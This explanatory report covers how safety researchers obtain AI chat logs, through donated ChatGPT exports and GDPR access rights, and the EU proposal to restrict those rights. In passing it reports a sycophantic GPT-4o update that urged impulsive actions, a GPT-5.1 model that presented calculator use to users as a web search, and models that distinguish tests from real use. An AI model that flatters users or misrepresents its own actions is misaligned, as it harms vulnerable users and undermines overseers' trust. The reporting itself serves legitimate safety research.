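# Researchers' access to AI chat logs: exports, donor control and data governance

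## What chat logs contain, who holds them and why safety researchers want them

A chat log is the stored record of a person's conversations with an AI chatbot. It contains both sides' messages, along with data such as the time of each message and the name of the model that answered. The log is kept on the servers of the provider, the company that runs the chatbot, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude.

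AI safety researchers want chat logs because the logs show how a chatbot behaves with its users over months and in situations that testers did not anticipate. Logs also contain some of the most private things people write, so researchers outside the companies have had to look for ways to get access. Some ask users to download and donate their chat histories, while others use conversations that someone has already published or data that providers choose to release. European law may offer another way to get ChatGPT logs. Each route gives researchers different evidence and exposes users to different risks.

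The volume of chat logs is enormous. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (3 December 2026). It had 900 million weekly users in February. Other chatbots have far fewer users. The market researcher Sensor Tower put Claude at 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Daily Star's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly active users, data shows*.

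### What a log records and what it leaves out

One entry in a log might look like this (the example is invented):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Role | assistant |
| Text | Here is a firm but polite email asking your landlord to return the deposit. |
| Time | 14 November 2026, 22:07 |
| Model | example-model-2 |

The entry before it would hold the user's request. The two together make one turn, and a series of turns makes a conversation. Real ChatGPT logs have a few more fields. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a study of the histories that 300 users donated, lists an ID for each conversation and each message, the creation time, the model used and the type of content. The provider may hold much more. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the US civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, mentions error logs, refusals, breaches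 of usage policy, and the user's device and location.

Chat logs record only what passed through the chat window. The entry above doesn't show whether the user sent the email or got the deposit back, or whether the landlord existed. Nicholas gives the similar example of a request for an email chasing an unpaid bill, which could come from someone in an awkward situation with an associate or from someone running a phishing scam. What users write may also be fiction. *When Chatbots Accommodate*, a 2026 study of companion chatbots, began with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after excluding short ones and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity.

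Harm is even harder to see in a chat log. If a distressed person stops writing, the log looks the same whether they went to sleep, rang a friend or hurt themselves. To connect a chatbot's behaviour with an outcome, researchers need something besides the log, such as an interview or a medical record. For that reason, the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit planning shared data infrastructure for this research, wants to link transcripts to health and loneliness scores.

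### Where invented tests fall short

Most safety testing doesn't use chat logs. Testers write prompts, feed them to a model and grade the answers. This method is cheap and repeatable, and it doesn't expose anyone's private life. It also suits dangers that are very rare but severe, where waiting for a real case would be irresponsible. But testers have to think of a problem before they can test for it, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

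OpenAI has measured both effects. In a method it calls Deployment Simulation, the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes the old model's last reply, has a new model write a replacement and grades the result. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% for real traffic and almost 100% for traditional test sets. The method would also have caught, before release, a GPT-5.1 behavior that nobody had written a test for, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search.

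Researchers can test a chatbot without real users by having a second language model play the user. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic this is by extracting the tasks from 1,000 real dialogues and giving them to seven simulated users. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation. The six simulators built on general-purpose models averaged between 309 and 2,102, and the seventh, trained on real chats, averaged 90. The simulated users also tended to disclose more about themselves and give far more praise. This made them easier to serve, so tests that rely on them may overstate how well a chatbot performs. Liu and colleagues needed real conversations to find these differences. The comparison is harder for people in distress. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a mental-health test that uses simulated users, concedes that the right standard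 of realism is unclear, since people do not talk to a chatbot as they talk to a therapist.

Short tests are particularly weak at assessing long conversations. A request that looks harmless by itself may mean something else after earlier signs of distress, and those signs can be in a separate conversation, as OpenAI explains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The company tests for this with conversations that emulate high-risk cases, and reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Invented tests can therefore cover long conversations to some extent, but the people who write them first need to know how such conversations go, and chat logs are the best source for that.

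The same is true of slow change in a user. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024. Over the following months it became his confidant, according to court filings summarised by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised his family's lawyers. No single session would show that shift, which is why a Stanford study of 19 users who reported harm also worked from their logs. Long histories also show less dramatic changes. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion from the model rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Some of that rise may reflect the model more than the users, since it was most noticeable after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

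Crises are rare enough that a small sample of users can easily miss them. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those shares still hold for 1.2 billion users, they come to 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week. Yet a random sample of 300 users would include, on average, 0.45 people from the first group and 0.21 from the second, and there is about a 64% chance that it would include nobody from the first. To find a hundred people in the first group from one week of use, researchers would need to start with about 67,000 users. Longer chat histories help because they can include crises from earlier months.

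Researchers cannot get these rates from prepared tests. OpenAI scored its then-new GPT-5 model at 91% on more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. But the company had picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rate does not represent ordinary use. Logs are less useful for very rare events. OpenAI does not expect Deployment Simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and deliberately hard tests remain the better tool for such cases.

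Researchers also want chat logs to study the effects of model updates. In late April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recounts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its prepared tests had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test before launch tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began a full rollback. A test for sycophancy is easy enough to write once someone knows it is needed, and OpenAI said it would add one.

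Researchers also can't rely on users to report every failure. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that when it had AI systems review millions of conversations, they found some failures that seemed imperceptible to users.

Old public conversations can stand in for private ones to some extent. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, reran Deployment Simulation at OpenAI with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the simulation predicted the rates of bad behaviour in real use to within roughly a factor of three on average. It was much less accurate for failures involving agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools. The result is encouraging for outside researchers, but measuring the accuracy of predictions from public data required OpenAI's private logs.

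### Who holds the logs, and why they hold back

Only the provider has everyone's logs. Other researchers rely on people who agree to share theirs, which introduces selection bias, the error that arises because people who share their logs differ from those who don't. People in a crisis may not want to join a study, while people angry at a provider may be eager to. The provider's own research can also have some selection bias. For Deployment Simulation, OpenAI used only the conversations of users who allow it to improve its models with their data.

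In 2024 Nicholas found that no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. Company usage reports and a research exchange at OpenAI have since changed the situation somewhat, but the reasons he gave for companies' reluctance still apply.

Privacy is the strongest of them. People ask chatbots for medical advice and for something close to therapy, and employees paste in confidential business data. Much of this is personal data, which in EU law means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Users did not expect a stranger at a university to read what they wrote to a chatbot. *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, a 2026 study of donated ChatGPT histories, describes this as a problem of "contextual integrity", the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Users who fear exposure may also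 stop using chatbots in ways that help them.

The usual remedy is de-identification, which means removing names, contact details and other direct identifiers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used software that automatically replaced people and places in donated chat histories with generic labels as the histories arrived. But what someone writes can still identify them after their name is removed. If a woman writes that she is the only midwife on a small island and then describes her divorce, her neighbours will know who she is. Working out who wrote a de-identified log in this way is called re-identification. Researchers therefore use rules as well as software. *EduWild* (2026) plans to release its collection of conversations with chatbots that teachers set up only under an agreement that forbids re-identification.

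University researchers must also get approval from an ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board, or IRB) for research on people, and the board can attach conditions. On their board's advice, Karnam and colleagues will delete the donated histories within three years of the project's end.

Legal liability is also a concern. A provider can break privacy law by passing on personal data without a proper legal basis, and the logs it shares may be evidence against it. The public knows how ChatGPT talked to Adam Raine because his family found the conversations and sued; according to the filings, the chatbot mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. Providers have an obvious reason to keep similar logs private. For the public, this is a poor argument for secrecy, since the logs that would matter most in court are often the ones that safety researchers most need.

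A more ordinary worry is that a rival could train a cheaper model to imitate the answers in the logs. Nicholas cites a UC Berkeley team whose model, trained for $300 on 70,000 conversations that users had shared online, came close to the leading models of 2023. The risk is real for large releases of raw text, but it is much smaller when a few researchers analyse logs on a system they cannot copy from. The Berkeley team also needed no help from a provider to get its data.

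Providers may also worry about their reputation, since researchers may find that people use a product for ugly purposes or that it works less well than advertised. No provider is likely to cite this as its reason for refusing access, but the concern can shape research even where access exists. The Center for Humane Technology points out that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. It adds that a company may hesitate to give access while its rivals don't, which is understandable, since the company that shares will get the bad headlines.

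Providers can avoid much of this by publishing aggregate statistics (counts and shares computed over many users) instead of conversations. OpenAI's 0.15% figure is an example. Such statistics carry little privacy risk and can cover the whole user base, which no donation study can do. However, outsiders cannot recalculate them. OpenAI says that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms. A researcher who defines "suicidal planning" differently cannot check how much that would change the figure.

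### Three questions for comparing the cases

A researcher may get a person's full chat history over several years, a handful of conversations or only a percentage, with or without information about the person's life outside the chat.

The minimum control users have over their chat logs is consent at the start. They may also be able to choose which conversations to hand over, see what the software has removed, or withdraw their data later. These protections can conflict. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* protected donors by keeping no link between them and their histories, but without that link it could not delete a history if a donor changed their mind.

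Sometimes the user can refuse researchers access to a chat log, sometimes an ethics board or a court can, and very often the provider can. A right to refuse protects the people whose words are in the log when they hold it themselves. A provider that refuses may be protecting those people or shielding itself from scrutiny, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

Deployment Simulation gives outside researchers failure rates but no private conversations. Users can keep their chats out of the study by not letting OpenAI use them to improve its models, though few people will have had safety research in mind when they made that choice. OpenAI decides what to publish and whether to give researchers more if they ask.

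## The ChatGPT export and the legal right behind it

ChatGPT users can download their own logs and give them to anyone, so a researcher who finds enough willing users doesn't need OpenAI's agreement. Studies such as the one by Karnam and colleagues, which used 300 donated histories, depend on this. In the EU, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, also gives people a legal right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. This right of access matters most where the download is incomplete, and the European Commission has proposed restricting the right.

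### How a user gets the file

According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a signed-in user requests an export by opening Settings, going to Data controls, selecting Export and confirming. OpenAI then prepares a ZIP file and sends a link by email or text message, which can take up to seven days. The link works only for someone signed in to the account that made the request, and it expires 24 hours after it arrives. After that, the user has to request a new export.

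OpenAI offers the export on its Free, Plus and Pro plans and in eligible workspaces of ChatGPT Edu, its version for educational institutions. The export isn't available on ChatGPT Business or Enterprise, or to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Studies that rely on exports will therefore miss what people do in their employers' ChatGPT workspaces. Some employees ask work questions from personal accounts, but those conversations may not be typical of workplace use.

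Users can also request an export through the Privacy Portal, which handles requests about personal data. They declare that they have a consumer ChatGPT account and select "Download my data". People who can't sign in can use this route, though they may still have to prove that the account is theirs through its email address or phone number. A parent who wanted a dead child's conversations would probably need access to the child's inbox or phone.

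A participant who requests her file on Monday might receive the link at 11 p.m. on Thursday and have until 11 p.m. on Friday to download it. A week later, she may have forgotten the study. Researchers can't count on finishing in one session, so they have to send reminders and accept that some people will drop out. In *Fulfilling data access obligations*, Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024) drew on twelve data donation projects that collected files from platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. They report that difficult access raises drop-out and biases the sample. The remaining sample may overrepresent people who are good at answering emails.

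OpenAI's instructions don't mention a way to choose which conversations go into the file. When Hase and colleagues checked in May 2024, Facebook and Instagram let users limit their files by type of data and by period, TikTok only by type, and X not at all. A ChatGPT user who wants to donate six months of homework help but not the conversations about her marriage has to remove the marriage conversations herself or trust the study's software to do it. Researchers have built such software for social media files, including Port and the Data Donation Module, which extract and anonymise the relevant data on the donor's device before sending anything to the researchers.

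Researchers can avoid exports by scraping, in which a program copies conversations from the screen or web page. A study of Character.AI users, for example, relied on a browser tool. Hase and colleagues class scraping as an adversarial method because it doesn't rely on the platform's goodwill. A provider can forbid automated collection in its terms of service and close the accounts of people who do it, but it can hardly object to users downloading a file that it offers them.

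### What the file holds and what may be missing

OpenAI says only that the ZIP file contains "your chat history and other relevant account data". Karnam and colleagues give some more detail by listing the fields in their donated histories. Several things a safety researcher would want appear in neither description.

| Item | What OpenAI or researchers have documented |
|---|---|
| Messages of both sides | Included, as "chat history" |
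| IDs, creation times, model name, type of content | Absent from OpenAI's description, but Karnam and colleagues list them |
| Deleted chats | Nothing; probably absent, since they are no longer in the user's history |
| Temporary chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of the history | Nothing; probably absent for the same reason |
| System instructions, the hidden text that a provider places before a conversation | Nothing |
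| Safety flags, the labels that a provider's detection systems attach to messages or accounts | Nothing |
| Exact model version | The model's name only |

The loss of deleted and temporary chats is unlikely to be random. People have most reason to delete a conversation, or keep it out of their history, when it is embarrassing or frightening. A user might delete everything she wrote on the worst night of her year, leaving a log that could look calm. Researchers can ask donors whether they delete chats, but they can't find out from the log itself. Including deleted chats in exports would weaken the simplest control users have over who reads their conversations.

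Without safety flags, a researcher can see how ChatGPT answered a person in distress but not whether OpenAI's systems detected it. If the chatbot gave no helpline number, the detection system may have missed the signs, or it may have detected them and the model may still have answered badly. The two failures would need different fixes, and only OpenAI can tell which one occurred.

The missing model version is a smaller problem, but it affects studies of updates. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 had the same public name as the versions before and after it. If the export gives only that name, researchers have to infer the version from the date of each message. This works well enough for most of the year, but badly for the few days when OpenAI was rolling the update out or back, because two users could get different versions at the same hour. A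 change to the system instructions is even harder to detect, because the model's name needn't change.

Researchers who work with donated social media data know this uncertainty well. In all twelve projects that Hase and colleagues reviewed, researchers reported that the platforms gave no information about whether the files were complete. Most of the projects also lacked explanations of how the files were structured or what the measurements meant. When an activity is missing from such a file, researchers can't tell whether it never happened or the company left it out.

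### The rights of access and portability

Under Article 15, anyone may ask a company whether it holds personal data about them and, if it does, receive a copy. The company must also explain what it uses the data for and who has received the data. Article 12 sets the procedure. The company has one month to answer, with up to two more if the requests are complex or numerous. It can't normally charge for this, and it must answer an electronic request in a commonly used electronic format. If it refuses, it has to give its reasons within a month and tell the person how to complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

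The right of access covers more than the export. Hase and colleagues explain that companies may offer download tools, but these tools must never limit what people have a right to receive. When the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems asked Facebook for all his data, the company replied that its download tool provided everything "relevant" for users. Austria's Supreme Court rejected this argument, as René Mahieu, who researches the right of access, recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025). OpenAI also uses the word "relevant" to describe its export. That doesn't show that it withholds anything, but it does mean that a donor can ask for more than the ZIP file and cite case law in support.

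How much more she would get depends on the item. A safety flag on her account is information about an identifiable person, so it should fall under Article 15. OpenAI could object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people evade its filters, since the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others. Deleted and temporary chats are covered for as long as OpenAI holds copies that it can link to her. The system instructions are harder to claim, because most of that text is presumably the same for every user and not about any one of them. Hase and colleagues note that a company may have to supply extra information if people need it to understand their data. A donor could argue that a chatbot's replies are hard to understand without the system instructions, though a court might well disagree.

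Article 20 adds a right to data portability, intended to let people move their data from one service to another. Companies must provide the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", which suits researchers better than screenshots. A user can also ask the company to send the data directly to another organisation where this is technically feasible. In principle that organisation could be a university, so the participant wouldn't have to use a link that expires. However, the law doesn't oblige companies to build the necessary connection.

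The right to portability also covers less data than the right of access. It applies only to data the person has "provided" to the company, and only where the company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. A user's prompts clearly qualify. EU regulators also include data a company records while someone uses its service, but not the conclusions it draws about that person, which would exclude safety flags. It is less clear whether the chatbot's replies qualify. Those replies matter more than the prompts for safety research, so it would be risky for a study to rely on Article 20 alone.

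These rights apply to any chatbot offered to people in the EU, including Claude, Gemini, Grok, Character.AI and Replika, whatever the user's nationality and whether or not the service has an export button. The UK kept a nearly identical right of access after it left the EU. California residents have a right to know what larger businesses hold about them, and a business has 45 days to answer, which it can extend by another 45. Researchers have run donation studies in China, India and Pakistan. OpenAI's rules for the export mention plans but not countries, so people without such a law can use it too. However, OpenAI offers it to them by choice, and they would have little recourse if it removed the export or left fields out.

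### How often companies comply

People don't always get the complete copy they are legally entitled to. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, reviewed 121 access requests behind its own cases since 2018. Its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (April 2026) reports that only 16.5% had received a satisfactory answer, while 53.7% had received an incomplete one and almost 30% had received none.

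These figures don't measure how often an ordinary request to a chatbot provider succeeds. noyb brings cases against companies it suspects of breaking the law, so its caseload should contain more bad answers than a random sample would. It is also campaigning against the change to Article 12. The requests went to many kinds of company, including the shopping site AliExpress and the advertising broker Xandr, and noyb gives no separate figure for AI companies. It did count at most two requests per company so that a single offender couldn't dominate the results.

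noyb points out that its complainants had lawyers and could send repeated reminders, which most people can't, so typical results could be worse. Many of the requests also went to large technology companies with automated systems for answering them, and most of those requests still received an incomplete reply or none. Hase and colleagues likewise attribute the fourteen obstacles they found mostly to platforms not complying with the law. A donation study that needs more than the standard download should therefore plan for incomplete answers and long delays.

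### When a company may refuse

Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a company refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for example because it is repeated. People don't have to explain why they want their data, and the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that a company must provide the data whatever the reason. Mahieu calls the right "motive-blind". This helps data donation because participants can request their data solely to give them to a university.

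In March 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company can refuse a data request made solely to claim compensation afterwards (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24*, 2026, known as Brillen Rottler). An Austrian man had signed up for a family-run German optician's newsletter and asked for his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, and the man sought at least €1,000 in compensation. According to DLA Piper's *CJEU rules that a single DSAR can be refused as abusive* (2026), the optician pointed to published reports that the man had done the same to many companies and demanded money when they refused.

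The Court held that even a first request can be excessive if the person has an abusive intention, but the company has to prove that intention. Relevant circumstances include whether the person gave the data voluntarily and why, how soon the request followed, and whether they have made similar requests elsewhere and sought compensation. The Court also confirmed that people can claim damages when a company violates the right of access, but they have to show real harm and get nothing if their own conduct was its main cause. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises companies, warns that refusals are still hard to justify and that the judgment doesn't allow companies to refuse requests that are merely inconvenient.

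An ordinary ChatGPT donor would pass this test easily. She opened her account to use the chatbot, has usually used it for months before asking for her data, and doesn't want money from OpenAI. The researchers may pay her, but that gives her no reason to hope that OpenAI refuses her request. A study with hundreds of donors produces hundreds of similar requests at about the same time, which a provider might call suspicious, but each donor asks only once and for her own data.

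According to Inside Privacy's *EU court defines limits to the GDPR right of access*, the judgment means a request may be excessive when someone makes it for purposes other than learning about the processing and protecting their GDPR rights. Taken alone, that would describe most data donations. But the Court also requires an abusive intention and says companies should interpret the exception narrowly, so a donation seems unlikely to fall under it. National courts have not yet applied the ruling to anything like a research study.

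### The Commission's proposal and the case for it

In November 2025, four months before the judgment, the Commission had proposed to go further in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. One change would add to Article 12(5) that an access request is excessive when a person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The company could then refuse the request or charge for it.

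Mahieu's Verfassungsblog article shows that this wording has two possible meanings. It may only restate the existing ban on abusing the right of access. Or it may mean that using the right for any purpose other than data protection counts as abuse, in which case people would lose the right to access their data regardless of motive. The Commission's explanatory text didn't settle which meaning was intended, and it would also have treated "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive.

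The Commission bases its case on people who abuse the right. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), a working paper from the negotiations between governments, reproduces the Commission's examples. Some people provoke a refusal to demand compensation, others send requests only to harm the company, and others offer to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. The Commission also wanted a lower burden of proof for companies, because the person making the request holds most of the evidence of abuse. It expects the whole package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

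Business groups also want clearer limits. The German employers' federation BDA (2026) asks lawmakers to define in Article 12(5) when a request is abusive, and to exclude from access any data that employees "have themselves created or received". That describes almost everything in an employee's chatbot conversations at work. Since OpenAI offers no export for Business and Enterprise accounts, the exclusion could leave donation studies with no way to obtain workplace logs.

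The examples of abuse are convincing, and a small optician shouldn't have to pay €1,000 to a man who subscribed to its newsletter in order to sue. But Brillen Rottler now covers that situation, and the GDPR already allowed companies to refuse requests that amount to blackmail. On the broader reading, the Commission's wording would also let companies refuse requests that are not abusive, which the examples do not seem to justify.

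Critics have focused on this point. *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from the European digital rights network EDRi, names researchers among those for whom access requests are often the only practical way to uncover misuse of data. It asks that companies refusing a request at least have to give specific reasons within a short, fixed time. noyb adds that over 70% of the company data protection officers in its survey didn't consider these rights a significant workload. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities welcome a clearer definition of abuse in their joint opinion but want it tied to abusive intent. They object to a test based on purpose because the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights.

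### What the change would do to a donation study

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four past cases about workplace data. In one case, six Uber drivers had asked for data about how the company's systems matched, priced and rated their work. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely for the drivers in 2023. Under the new wording, Uber could have replied that the drivers were seeking evidence for an employment dispute rather than trying to protect their data.

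The same method works for chat logs. A woman in Spain might want to donate her ChatGPT history to a study of how the chatbot responds to distress. If she uses the export button, probably nothing changes at first, because OpenAI doesn't ask why she wants the data. The company would have to add that question before it could object to her answer.

If the researchers also want a participant's safety flags, she has to write to OpenAI for them. Today she can do so without giving a reason. On the broad reading of the proposal, OpenAI could refuse because her purpose is research, and the study's recruitment page would prove it. Mahieu expects people to get round the rule by simply stating that their purpose is data protection. Researchers can't easily rely on this, because no ethics board should approve a study that tells its participants to misstate their reasons. They could design a study that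 really is about data protection, such as one on how providers label vulnerable users, but limiting themselves to such studies would exclude much safety research.

The text on broad requests would create a further problem. The donor doesn't know what OpenAI calls its safety flags or whether they exist for her account, so it makes sense for her to ask for everything. If OpenAI may reject that request as undifferentiated, she has to name records she has never seen. Researchers could gradually build a list of records from the answers earlier donors received, but the first donors would have to make their requests without one.

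Refusals would also be hard to contest because each donor holds the right individually. A study with 300 participants could face 300 separate refusals, and each participant would have to decide whether to complain. If the provider instead charged €20 per request, the fees would total €6,000. In either case, the people who persisted would be unusually determined or unusually angry with the company, which would add to the selection bias donation studies already have.

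The proposed addition concerns access requests, so donors could still use Article 20 to obtain a portable copy of the data they provided. That copy would include their prompts and perhaps the replies, but not the flags. The export button would also remain, although companies would have less reason to keep the export complete. Today, a provider that dropped model names from its export would risk every donor filing an access request for them. If it could refuse those requests, it would have little to lose by leaving the names out.

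None of this would happen on the narrow reading, because donating data to a university isn't an abuse. But donors would have to wait for a court to choose between the readings, and a study's two-year grant may run out first.

### Where the proposal stands

The proposal was still before the European Parliament in mid-November 2026. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The EU's governments announced their position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

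Earlier in the year, the governments seemed to be moving away from the Commission's wording on access. A compromise text in the Council of the EU working paper of March 2026 dropped the reference to other purposes from the explanatory text. It would let a company refuse access if the company can demonstrate an abusive intention, which is close to both Brillen Rottler and the view of the data protection authorities. Donation studies could continue under that rule. Germany wanted a looser test, requiring only "reasonable grounds to believe" there was such an intention, so its later vote against the package does not show that it was defending the right of access.

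The governments had seven more months to change the March draft. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes their final position on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but doesn't mention access requests. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating the final law with the governments. Until that law takes effect, a donor in the EU can ask for her chat logs without giving a reason, and a provider that suspects abuse has to prove it.

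## Two paid donations of complete ChatGPT histories

Two research teams have paid people to export and donate their complete ChatGPT histories. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 donors in the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Their collection, InVivoGPT, holds about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams could follow the same person over several years, which OpenAI's published statistics don't allow, but they could learn little about people unwilling to share their chats for a few dollars.

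### From recruitment to deletion

Both teams recruited donors on crowdsourcing platforms, where people do short online tasks for money. Karnam and colleagues used Prolific, where researchers can select people who say they use ChatGPT, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used Clickworker. Before donating, people read what data the researchers wanted and what the risks were, and then agreed or left. Clickworker donors also had to confirm that the account was their own.

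The donor then requests her export, waits for the link and downloads the file. Some people need help with this. At Utrecht University, a research assistant guided 15 students through the process in person, which took 30 minutes to an hour each. Niek de Schipper, a research engineer at the University of Amsterdam who describes the study, considers the assistant's presence crucial because it motivates people to finish.

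The Utrecht students used Port, the on-device software that researchers also use for social media files. It showed them their conversations in a searchable table and sent nothing until they clicked to share. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's script removed names, email addresses and the account profile in the donor's browser, but it couldn't reliably remove references to workplaces, life events or other people. Karnam and colleagues left out the file with the donor's profile but mention no filter for the conversations, so a name typed into a chat would have reached them.

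Donors usually answer a survey as well, because a log doesn't record the writer's age or state of health. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) had 766 donors complete a standard depression questionnaire. The 195 with at least moderate symptoms devoted nearly twice the share of their conversations to mental health as the other donors did (5.7% against 3.1%). Yet in health-related conversations, ChatGPT pointed both groups to professional help about equally often (16.9% against 16.0%). The researchers needed the questionnaire to find this, because their best model using language alone ranked a donor with symptoms above one without in only 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

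| Step | InVivoGPT | Four-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | People with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity | Active ChatGPT users |
| When | July 2025 to January 2026 | December 2025 to February 2026 |
| Payment | $5 for the conversations, $2 for the survey, $3 for files such as PDFs and images, $1 for the list of shared chats, $1 for ratings of ChatGPT's answers | A fixed sum at or above the local minimum wage for the time needed |
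| Storage | Secure servers | University storage that only the team can open |
| Afterwards | Deletion within three years of the project's end | Partial access for other academics; no deletion date |

An InVivoGPT donor could earn up to $12. Only the conversations were compulsory, so donors could withhold their uploaded documents and receive $3 less. This gave them some choice, but they still had to share the most private material. The average donor received $5 for 461 conversations, or about one cent each. Ethics boards worry about payments so large that people agree to things they would otherwise refuse, and $5 seems unlikely to have that effect on most people. But a low payment may attract people who care less than most about their privacy.

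There were too many conversations (138,000) to read by hand, so both teams used language models to label them. Karnam and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly because OpenAI already had the conversations, so no other company would see them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used OpenAI models, but they sent the first ten turns of each conversation to a Google model that groups similar texts. The terms of both services rule out training on the data, but a second technology company still processed part of the histories that donors had originally shared only with ChatGPT.

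### What changed over several years

OpenAI's usage studies report what people in general use ChatGPT for. The InVivoGPT histories cover 714 days on average, so Karnam and colleagues could also see how individual people's use changed. More donors began using ChatGPT as a companion, for social or empathetic exchanges rather than tasks or advice. The share who did so at least once a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Companion exchanges grew from 5.7% to just 9.1% of the average donor's turns, so most donors were probably having an occasional personal chat. These exchanges made up 35% of turns in voice conversations, compared with 14% elsewhere. Donors revealed personal data in more than 35% of companion turns, about twice the rate when they used ChatGPT as an assistant or adviser.

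The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to around 60% by the end of the data, while the share of users' messages that treated it like a person stayed between 20% and 30%. Karnam and colleagues conclude that the model changed more than its users did. This matters for safety because OpenAI can adjust the model's language far more easily than people's responses to it.

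The measure is loose, however. It counts "I" in ChatGPT's messages and "you" or "please" in the user's, so "Can you fix this table?" would count as treating the chatbot like a person. GPT-4o's labels for human-like language were also wrong in nearly a fifth of the messages the team checked. The rise is more convincing than the percentages, because the team used the same definition and labelling model for every year.

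The exports also record when ChatGPT saves notes about a user for later conversations, a function called memory. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found 2,050 such notes in the histories of 80 InVivoGPT donors. Only 4% followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that"; ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked. A search for set phrases will miss some requests, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall result. About a third of the donors had health information in their notes, although OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT shouldn't proactively remember sensitive details.

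### A comparison with people who knew they had an audience

Before InVivoGPT, researchers who wanted raw conversations often used WildChat, which comes from a chatbot service whose users knew that their chats would be shared. WildChat is far larger, with 2.6 million users, but about 95% of them had only one conversation. Just 837 met InVivoGPT's entry rule. Karnam and colleagues drew 300 of these heavy users at random and compared them with their own donors:

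| Average | WildChat's heavy users | InVivoGPT donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days of activity | 333 | 714 |
| Length of a conversation | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |

The 16.6-hour average probably reflects long breaks more than time spent typing. People return to old conversations after days or weeks, and a few very long gaps would raise the average considerably. The number of turns is a better measure of conversation length, and it is more than twice as high in InVivoGPT.

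Karnam and colleagues argue that WildChat suffers from the observer effect, in which people behave differently when they know someone is recording them. Someone who expects strangers to read a chat may ask for help with a spreadsheet but not mention a drinking problem. The InVivoGPT donors wrote nearly all their messages before they had heard of the study, so the study could hardly have influenced what they wrote.

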